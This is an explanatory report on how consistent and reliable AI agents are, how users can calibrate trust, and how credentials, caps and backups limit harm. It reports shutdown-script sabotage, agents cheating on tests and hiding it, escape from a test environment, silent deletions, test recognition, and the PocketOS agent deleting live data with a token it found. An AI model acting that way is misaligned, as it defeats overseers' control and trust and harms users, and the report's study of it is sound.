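Long reasoning may not be what causes the scatter. Some questions may allow a short plausible argument for only one or two of the options, but a long one for all four. A model might also reason longer on attempts where it gets confused. When the researchers varied the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model can think, larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This result makes a simple causal explanation less likely. An unusually long run is therefore a reason for suspicion, but telling the agent to think less probably wouldn't make it more consistent.

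### The same data measured differently

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism of the results on size, showing that the logarithmic measure exaggerates the effect in the table above. On this measure, a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine and a wrong one once has an error-incoherence of 1.000. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, the score is 0.125. As models get more accurate, more of their questions resemble the first case, so the score can rise even if they change their answers less often.

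Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the original answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The science questions gave the same result. Larger models therefore answered these questions more consistently, and the apparent increase in incoherence came largely from the choice of ratio.

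The finding about length is less vulnerable to this criticism. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. In the worked example, lower accuracy reduces error-incoherence, but on these questions error-incoherence rose.

Graham and colleagues also ran their own test, designed to catch only glaring contradictions. They wrote 175 short questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers is fine to drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then grouped the replies into positions, treating two positions as different only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, took an average of about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 replies were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

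Graham and colleagues chose clear questions because varied answers don't always reveal a fault. A request may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the options. They cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. The models largely stopped doing this once the instructions gave the shutdown priority over the task. If the Lisbon agent varies its choice between equally good hotels, it may be indifferent, and the user has little reason to mind.

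Further training can also easily damage this kind of consistency. Graham and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure computer code to describe itself 20 times. It gave five incompatible identities, while the original model gave the same one every time. The training also made the model worse at mathematics, so some of the inconsistency may come from a loss of ability, but other narrowly trained versions contradicted themselves without any such loss. In a small trial, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency. A company that adapts a good model to its own business therefore can't assume that the result will be as consistent as the original.

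### From answers to actions

An agent has more ways to be inconsistent than a model that answers questions, because it has to choose tools, put them in order and decide what inputs to give them. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents identical tasks repeatedly and scored how closely the runs matched, with 1 for a perfect match. The agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. The Lisbon agent would probably search the mailbox, open the calendar and look up flights each time, but might search for different dates or set a different price limit.

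About 60% of the differences began in the first two steps. Vague requests made the details 28% less consistent than structured requests did, a larger effect than the choice of model. A user who leaves a request open therefore gives the agent more discretion, which it uses less consistently.

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. If every step has to go right and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger openly available models were somewhat more reliable at each step, with a correlation of 0.36 between size and reliability. But accuracy fell during long runs, from an average of 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. Multiplying a constant success rate would therefore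 overestimate how often agents like these finish long tasks, though it would underestimate this for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of whether agents have become more dependable. It uses four questions borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes when conditions change (robustness), whether it can tell when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). "Predictability" here covers only the agent's confidence in its own work, not a user's ability to foresee what the agent will do.

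To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run a task several times and calculate the share of successes, p. The score for the task is

$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score is also twice the chance that two independent runs have the same outcome, minus one. When an agent's success rate improves from 80% to 95%, its outcome score rises from 0.36 to 0.81, meaning it has become more consistent, but its error-incoherence also rises, from 0.80 to 0.95. The outcome score is more relevant for a user who wants to know whether tomorrow's run will turn out like today's.

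Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the randomness in how it generates text, but runs still varied, partly because of rounding in the arithmetic and changing loads on the servers.

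Over those 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others. They tended to take similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. That is plausible for the order of the steps. For outcomes, another explanation is that a weak model can score well on consistency by failing every time. The researchers noticed this on some of GAIA's harder tasks, where low accuracy probably led to consistent failure. Such consistency makes a weak agent easy to predict, but it isn't a reason to delegate to it.

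Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because its share of successes will differ from one half by chance. The study covers only two benchmarks, with a single harness for each.

### When the agent says how sure it is

An inconsistent agent is easier to tolerate if it warns the user of its failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task, then checked two properties of the ratings.

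Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If its stated confidence is 80% after each of 50 tasks, it should have succeeded in about 40 of them. Earlier models were often overconfident, but recent ones are noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's.

Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The researchers measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which results to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Recent agents have therefore become better at estimating how often they fail on open-ended work, but not at recognising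 which attempts failed.

Even a perfect rating of this sort would be available only after the agent had finished. The Lisbon user could use it to decide which reservations to check first, but not whether to delegate the trip.

### Rephrased requests and broken rules

Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents under changed conditions. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Rewording a request without changing its meaning hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA, though the newest models generally did somewhat better. An agent might handle "departing Friday morning" correctly but book the wrong day when the user writes "leaving on Friday AM". The user would see this as inconsistency because they believe they asked for the same thing twice.

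Compliance with rules improved more clearly. On τ-bench, each supplier's most capable model had the highest compliance, and the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The results on staying within scope were worse, since agents that completed more tasks didn't overstep less. This may be because τ-bench checks a short list of fairly definite customer-service rules, while much of the overstepping in the other tests involved limits the user hadn't spelled out.

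The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average.

### Whether enough capability would settle the matter

Unless an agent is perfect, its reliability needs to be measured separately from its capability, because accuracy doesn't show whether it always fails the same identifiable tasks, which its owner can fix or avoid, or different ones on each run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully say that it is certain every time. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

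The objection is stronger for any one kind of task. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time scores at least 0.96 for the consistency of its outcomes, whether or not its supplier worked on reliability. If the user's needs stay the same, inconsistency should eventually become a small problem as agents improve.

For harder work, the newest evidence supports the reply. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents five times each on engineering tasks in code they hadn't seen before, and gave partial credit for incomplete work. The two strongest models earned full credit at similar rates, Claude Opus 5.5 in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on only 9, while Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5, and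 someone who needs a single attempt to work, with Astra.

The same test shows that an overall score can hide inconsistency. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more than any other model within individual tasks, yet its total score was the most stable because its good and bad runs cancelled out across tasks. A supplier selling the agent to thousands of people might see almost the same success rate every week, while each customer found its work unpredictable.

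Some failures of capable agents are quite repeatable, however. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared performance on clean tasks with performance on versions that contained added hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Among the 13 models that made four attempts at each task, every one lost more tasks by failing all four attempts than by succeeding in only some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even when a single success in four was enough. So it isn't a general rule that strong agents fail at random, and trying again is often no remedy. (An agent that fails four times may still have done four different wrong things, which matters if some of them do damage.)

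### Which kinds of predictability rise with capability

Agents become more predictable as they grow more capable when the task is clear and a good result can be defined in advance. Larger models change their answers less on questions with a known solution, leading models seldom contradict themselves on questions with a clear answer, and newer agents follow the stated rules of a job such as customer service more reliably. Their average confidence has also become a better guide to how often they succeed.

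The evidence doesn't show a similar improvement in people's ability to predict an agent's exact steps, or in agents' ability to recognize their own failures in open-ended work. On difficult tasks, two leading agents with nearly the same success rate can differ widely in how often they repeat a success. A user therefore can't infer an agent's consistency from its capability and has to check it over repeated runs.

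Even when greater capability makes an agent more reliable, users may not see the improvement, because they tend to give better agents bigger jobs. Suppose one mistake is enough to spoil a task, and a new agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per step as the old one, getting each step right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%. If its user replaces 20-step tasks with 200-step ones, the new agent will complete about 82% of them correctly, as often as the old agent did on the shorter ones.

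## What suppliers and users can learn from tests

The Lisbon user has seen the agent book three trips without a mistake and wonders whether to stop checking its bookings. Warranted trust is reliance that matches how the agent will behave. The user can therefore stop checking if the agent will keep booking the right flights, but not if it will eventually book the wrong week.

Confidence is the belief that the agent will do well, which is most of what Falcone and Castelfranchi mean by trust. A user can be very confident in a bad agent. Habit is reliance that continues because nothing has interrupted it. For example, someone might turn on automatic approval for good reasons and leave it on after the supplier replaces the model. The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users could reflect warranted trust, misplaced confidence or habit, and the approval figures alone aren't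 enough to tell which.

People can also trust an agent too little. Someone who rereads every booking by an agent that never gets one wrong is wasting time. Trust may also be warranted for one task but not another, since an agent that books flights very well may mishandle email.

### What each side can see

A supplier can run its agent on thousands of tasks before release, repeat each one, and use copies of websites where a wrong booking does no harm. But the supplier has to guess what customers will ask for, and it often can't see whether they were happy with the result.

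The user knows exactly what they wanted and whether they got it, but sees only a few runs, mostly of the same kind. They may also miss some mistakes. For example, if the agent sends a colleague a tactless email, the colleague may never mention it.

Users can pool their experience. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts and sorted with a language model. About 41% of the reports describe no real damage, and 3.4% (121 reports) describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and like the Reddit complaints, they show what can go wrong but not how often.

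### How people generalise from what they have seen

Most users judge how an agent will handle new tasks by the work they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called this the "human generalization function". The function takes a question and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

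They showed with an example how a better model can serve its user worse. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns A's limits, uses it only for arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers. Another user sees B solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds come up equally often, a third of B's answers are wrong, even though B can answer everything that A can.

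To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revisions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt them, and collected 18,972 responses. Participants revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

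Vafa and colleagues then trained a small model to predict these beliefs, and compared its predictions with how eight language models actually did. The score for each question was

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't, and α is the weight on mistakes. With α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. With α = 99, it suits one who has to be 99% sure. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached.

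GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best for the relaxed user (0.569) but worst for the cautious user (0.379). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion needs some care, because the eight scores for the cautious user all fell between 0.379 and 0.392. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and dividing by the highest possible total removes any credit for getting fewer of them wrong. The figures mainly show that people were about equally bad at predicting all eight models' mistakes. On average, they would have put the chance of success at roughly 60% for questions the model then got wrong. GPT-4 would still have given fewer wrong answers than a weaker model to the same questions.

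The participants also saw only one answer and didn't know which model had produced it, whereas a regular user sees many answers and may have read about the model's weaknesses. Even so, a user who has watched an agent find a clever rail connection will probably assume, perhaps wrongly, that it can count the nights in a hotel booking.

### Whether easy tasks are safe

A natural rule for users is to delegate what they would find easy themselves and check what they would find hard. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether that rule would have worked for 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project. They used additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule, and had people estimate how hard each task would be.

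Every family of models did worse on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty was a good guide, on average, to where models would fail. But models still got some easy questions wrong. A model that could add numbers of 50 digits or more might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

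The newer models' failures were also harder to notice. Early models often produced something that wasn't an answer, which alerted the user. Later ones almost always gave a plausible answer, so more of their failures looked like correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, they often accepted wrong ones. People judged reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which take little effort to check.

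The newest model in the study dates from 2023, and the researchers left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a later online document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These anecdotes couldn't show whether such failures had become rarer.

Later work gives the users' rule more support. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on 160 puzzles about finding the best explanation. People were right 84.6% of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7% of the time, which is below chance, on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models failed. Someone who found one of these puzzles easy therefore had good reason to expect most models to get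 it right. However, the study covers only one kind of puzzle, and models can still make an occasional absurd mistake despite a strong correlation.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for those mistakes by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants.

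The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of being right each time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time.

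The top five models each solved at least one problem in every family, so they mostly failed because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked a skill entirely. Pictures caused 73% of wrong answers, and letting a model reason longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also tested single questions, without tools, so the exam doesn't measure agents. But an agent that works from screenshots of an airline's seat map depends on the skill whose failures caused most of the errors.

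A user who assumes that a leading model can do an easy task is much more likely to be right now than in 2024. It is less safe to assume that the model will do the task every time, and one success is poor evidence that it will.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a supplier runs its agent 300 times and sees no serious failure. The true failure rate might still be above zero, because an agent that fails rarely can easily get through 300 runs. If it fails with probability q on each run, independently of the others, its chance of a clean record is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

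$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If an agent completes 300 independent test runs without failing, the supplier can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. An agent that fails on average once in 200 runs would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300. For large numbers of runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

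| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Lisbon user's three good trips therefore show very little on their own. Even twenty would be consistent with an agent that ruins one trip in ten. The supplier's 300 runs are much stronger evidence, but they could still miss a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 serious failures if 10 million people each delegated one task. Tests can rule out common failures with fairly few runs, but to show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a supplier would need about three million runs without one.

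The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 tasks, and the agent tends to fail the same tasks every time, the supplier has learned about only 60 tasks, and the bound rises to nearly 5%. A supplier can also fool itself by testing several versions and choosing the one that does best. If it tests ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure.

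Most importantly, the bound applies only if future tasks resemble the tested ones. Suppose one task in ten is of a kind the supplier never tried, such as booking for a passenger who uses a wheelchair. The 300 runs provide no evidence about those tasks. In the worst case, the agent fails all of them, and the overall failure rate is about 11%.

Repeated runs are still useful. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for medical assessment, with three runs each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run. Someone who tried such a model only once might have ranked it among the best. The paper also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which, in 83% of cases, a single-run ranking ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority result of three runs.

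### When the agent games the test

A high score is evidence of ability only if the agent earned it in the intended way. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A supplier that looked only at the scores from such a test would overestimate its agents' skill and miss what they had done to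 get those scores.

Cheating also matters outside tests, because users want actual results and not just the appearance of them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of these tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

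These are some of the results:

| Model | Supplier | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of neighbouring models is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 60%, so a user's choice of model can greatly affect how honestly the work gets done. Users would find that difference hard to discover from experience, because the job looks finished when a model cheats successfully.

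As with the tests of overstepping, the percentages don't show how often cheating happens in everyday use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to measure cheating. Most public safety data comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan's results have an advantage because it pays for the public tests itself and keeps its questions private, so that developers can't train on them. However, it also sells private tests to AI developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

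### When the agent recognises the test

Tests often differ from real use in ways an agent could notice. A test mailbox may contain only the ten emails that matter to the task, or the company may have an obviously invented name. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

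Suppose an agent recognises four out of five tests as tests and follows its instructions perfectly in those, but oversteps them 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real. It will overstep in only 1% of test runs, but in 5% of runs in actual use. More tests of the same kind will only measure the 1% more precisely.

An agent can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. A well-behaved agent could notice that a mailbox is fake and still treat it with care. But when an agent behaves well in a test it has recognised, the supplier can't tell whether it would behave the same way elsewhere.

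OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's very low cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios may therefore reflect good conduct, recognition of the test, or both, and no published result shows which.

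Suppliers can make tests harder for agents to recognise by building them from real requests and realistic surroundings, or they can monitor agents in actual use. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, so monitoring can't fully replace good tests.

### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and suppliers often replace both. Gray Swan dates its reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, but users could not have predicted this from their own experience with Opus 5. The next change could lead to more cheating, and users who carry on as before will be relying on the record of an agent they no longer have.

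The supplier can repeat its whole set of tests on the new version. A user can do something similar on a small scale by keeping a few old requests with known good answers and rerunning them without letting the agent pay or send anything. Ten runs without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so this won't reveal a rare fault, but it would almost certainly expose an agent that had started to get half the requests wrong.

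## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

The Lisbon user can decide beforehand which flights a capable agent may pick from, even though they can't foresee which one it will pick. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who can control an agent only in this way, by fixing a set of allowed decisions and letting the agent take its favourite. The agent knows more than the principal but has different preferences, and the principal can't pay it to choose differently.

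### Why a ceiling can beat both full control and full discretion

In the earlier landing-time model, θ is the best time to land on the 24-hour scale from 0 to 1. If the agent makes no random errors but favours later flights, preferring to land at θ + b, the user's average loss is b² when the agent chooses freely.

Now the user adds one rule, which is to land no later than 1 − b. When θ is below 1 − 2b, the agent's preferred time is under the ceiling and the rule changes nothing. When θ is higher, the agent lands exactly at the ceiling. The average loss becomes

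$$(1-2b)\,b^2 + \int_{1-2b}^{1}(1-b-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

For a bias of 0.2, or just under five hours, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The user picks the middle of the day without looking anything up | 0.083 |
| The agent chooses freely | 0.040 |
| The agent chooses any time up to 0.8 | 0.029 |

The ceiling affects the 40% of trips where the best time is later than 0.6. Without it, the user would land nearly five hours too late on all of these trips, sometimes after the conference had opened. With the ceiling, the user lands a little late on some and a little early on others, and the average loss on these trips falls from 0.040 to 0.013. On the other 60%, the user still benefits from everything the agent found in the calendar and the fares, information that would be lost if the user dictated the time.

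Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with proving in 1977 that a range of permitted choices is the best rule in this setting. They add that the best ceiling is the time the user would pick knowing only that the agent had hit the ceiling. Here the agent hits it when θ is between 0.6 and 1, and the middle of that range is 0.8.

The more biased an agent is, the lower its ceiling should be. At a bias of 0.5, or twelve hours, the right ceiling is the middle of the day, and the agent does no better than the user's own guess. At any smaller bias, delegating with the right ceiling beats guessing. Without a ceiling, delegating beats guessing only up to a bias of about seven hours. A ceiling therefore makes a good agent safer and also lets a user benefit from an agent too biased to be left to choose freely.

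The user has to know whether the agent prefers earlier or later flights, because a ceiling on landing time doesn't help with an agent that likes dawn flights. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) shows with a small example that a ceiling isn't always the best kind of limit. Put in terms of flights, the best landing time is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances, and the agent always wants to land 0.1 later. If the user permits only those two times, the agent always picks the right one, because the wrong one is further from what it wants. The best ceiling, 0.9, would still let it land at 0.5 when 0.4 was better. A user who knows which two flights could be best should therefore permit only those.

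### When the user can't put a figure on the bias

Most users have no estimate of b. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider the extreme case where the person delegating doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or to do harm. In their example, doctors know that a risky treatment will help 40% of patients. The doctors give the AI one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need it. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the doctors can check. The doctors therefore treat everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it.

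Checking the AI's advice against known totals therefore isn't enough. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of cases the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives only a fact that singles out 1% of them, it can cause doctors to treat at most 1% of patients wrongly. Raising that share increases both the good and the harm the AI could do. Few travel agents are out to harm their users, but the same limit also protects against incompetent ones. A company that books 500 trips a year could start by giving a new agent only the short European ones.

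*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports dividing work this way. It proves that handing over every kind of decision is rational only if the agent's values are almost identical to the user's. Handing over particular kinds of decision can make sense even when their values differ moderately, as long as the agent has a large enough advantage over the user in knowledge or ability.

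### The PocketOS deletion

These models all assume that the agent can't choose anything outside the permitted set. Limits stated only in words don't guarantee this, because agents sometimes overstep them. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

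In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane explained what had happened. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers try out changes. A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

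The next morning, customers came to collect their cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

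PocketOS's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. That may be right, but a model's later account of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Crane wrote that Railway's customers couldn't restrict what a token could do. But in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover one workspace or one project. He concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which token to choose, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work needed.

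### Credentials

An agent can't use a narrow credential for anything outside its scope, however the agent reasons. If Crane's token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the command to delete the volume. The agent could still have removed the wrong domain, because a narrow credential doesn't prevent mistakes within its scope. Narrowing one credential also doesn't restrict any others the agent may find.

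For the Lisbon trip, an agent with read-only access to the calendar can't move the meeting itself. If it can send email, though, it can ask the user's colleagues to move it, so the user has to consider the permissions together. An agent that can read every message in the mailbox may also be able to get into the user's other accounts, because many websites let people reset a password through a link sent by email. The user could avoid this by forwarding the organiser's invitation to the agent and keeping the rest of the mailbox closed, but then the agent wouldn't see a colleague's offer to share a taxi.

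### Isolation, undo and backups

An isolated environment guarantees that an agent's actions there won't affect the outside world, provided there is no way out. In PocketOS's staging environment, the way out was a token that also worked on the live system, and in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, it was an internet connection.

The Lisbon user could have the agent plan the whole trip on copies of the mailbox and calendar, with payment switched off. This would be harmless, but the user would still have no ticket. If the agent then starts again with the real accounts, it may make a different plan. It would be better to save the planned actions and carry out exactly those. Railway does something like this with its "staged changes". It collects changes to a project, shows the customer what would be different, and applies them only after the customer approves.

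Reversible actions let the agent work on the real system and give people time to correct it. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its dashboard, but the agent used an interface designed for programs, which erased the volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface, and Abdelwahab says the company's general approach is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

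The delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time, and it can't undo what other people have already seen or done. The Lisbon user can cancel a refundable ticket, but can't take back a tactless email after a colleague has read it. A harness that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes would let the user stop some of these mistakes, if the user checks the messages in that time.

Reversible choices often cost more. The evening flight costs 290 euros. If a refundable ticket costs 40 euros more, it is worth buying, on average, only when the chance of a wrong booking is above about 14%. With a reliable agent, the user would do better to buy the cheaper ticket and accept an occasional loss.

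Backups help when an action can't be undone, but they have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. The command that deleted PocketOS's data deleted its regular backups too. Railway says it also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster.

### Money and time

A prepaid card with 900 euros on it caps what an agent can spend with that card, but the agent could still spend it all on a booking for the wrong week. The card also doesn't limit promises that involve no payment yet, such as agreeing by email to share the rent of a flat in Lisbon.

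A spending cap also makes an agent's record more useful. After twenty trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%. If the cap limits the loss from a failed trip to 900 euros, the expected loss is no more than about 126 euros a trip, assuming that future trips resemble the past ones. A cap of 300 euros reduces that figure to about 42 euros. The user can't calculate a comparable figure for the mailbox, because nobody can say what the worst email would cost.

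Limits on time or the number of steps guarantee that a run ends, which helps when an agent would otherwise repeat the same search all night and run up a bill. They are much less useful against sudden harm, because a limit short enough to prevent a nine-second deletion would also prevent most useful work. A limit can also cause problems by stopping an agent after it has paid for a flight but before it has found a hotel.

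For a personal agent, an expiry date on its access may be more valuable. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects to open. If the Lisbon user's permission expires when the trip is booked, the agent can't use the mailbox a month later, when the supplier may have replaced the model. An agent can still do harm with a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

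### Rules that software enforces

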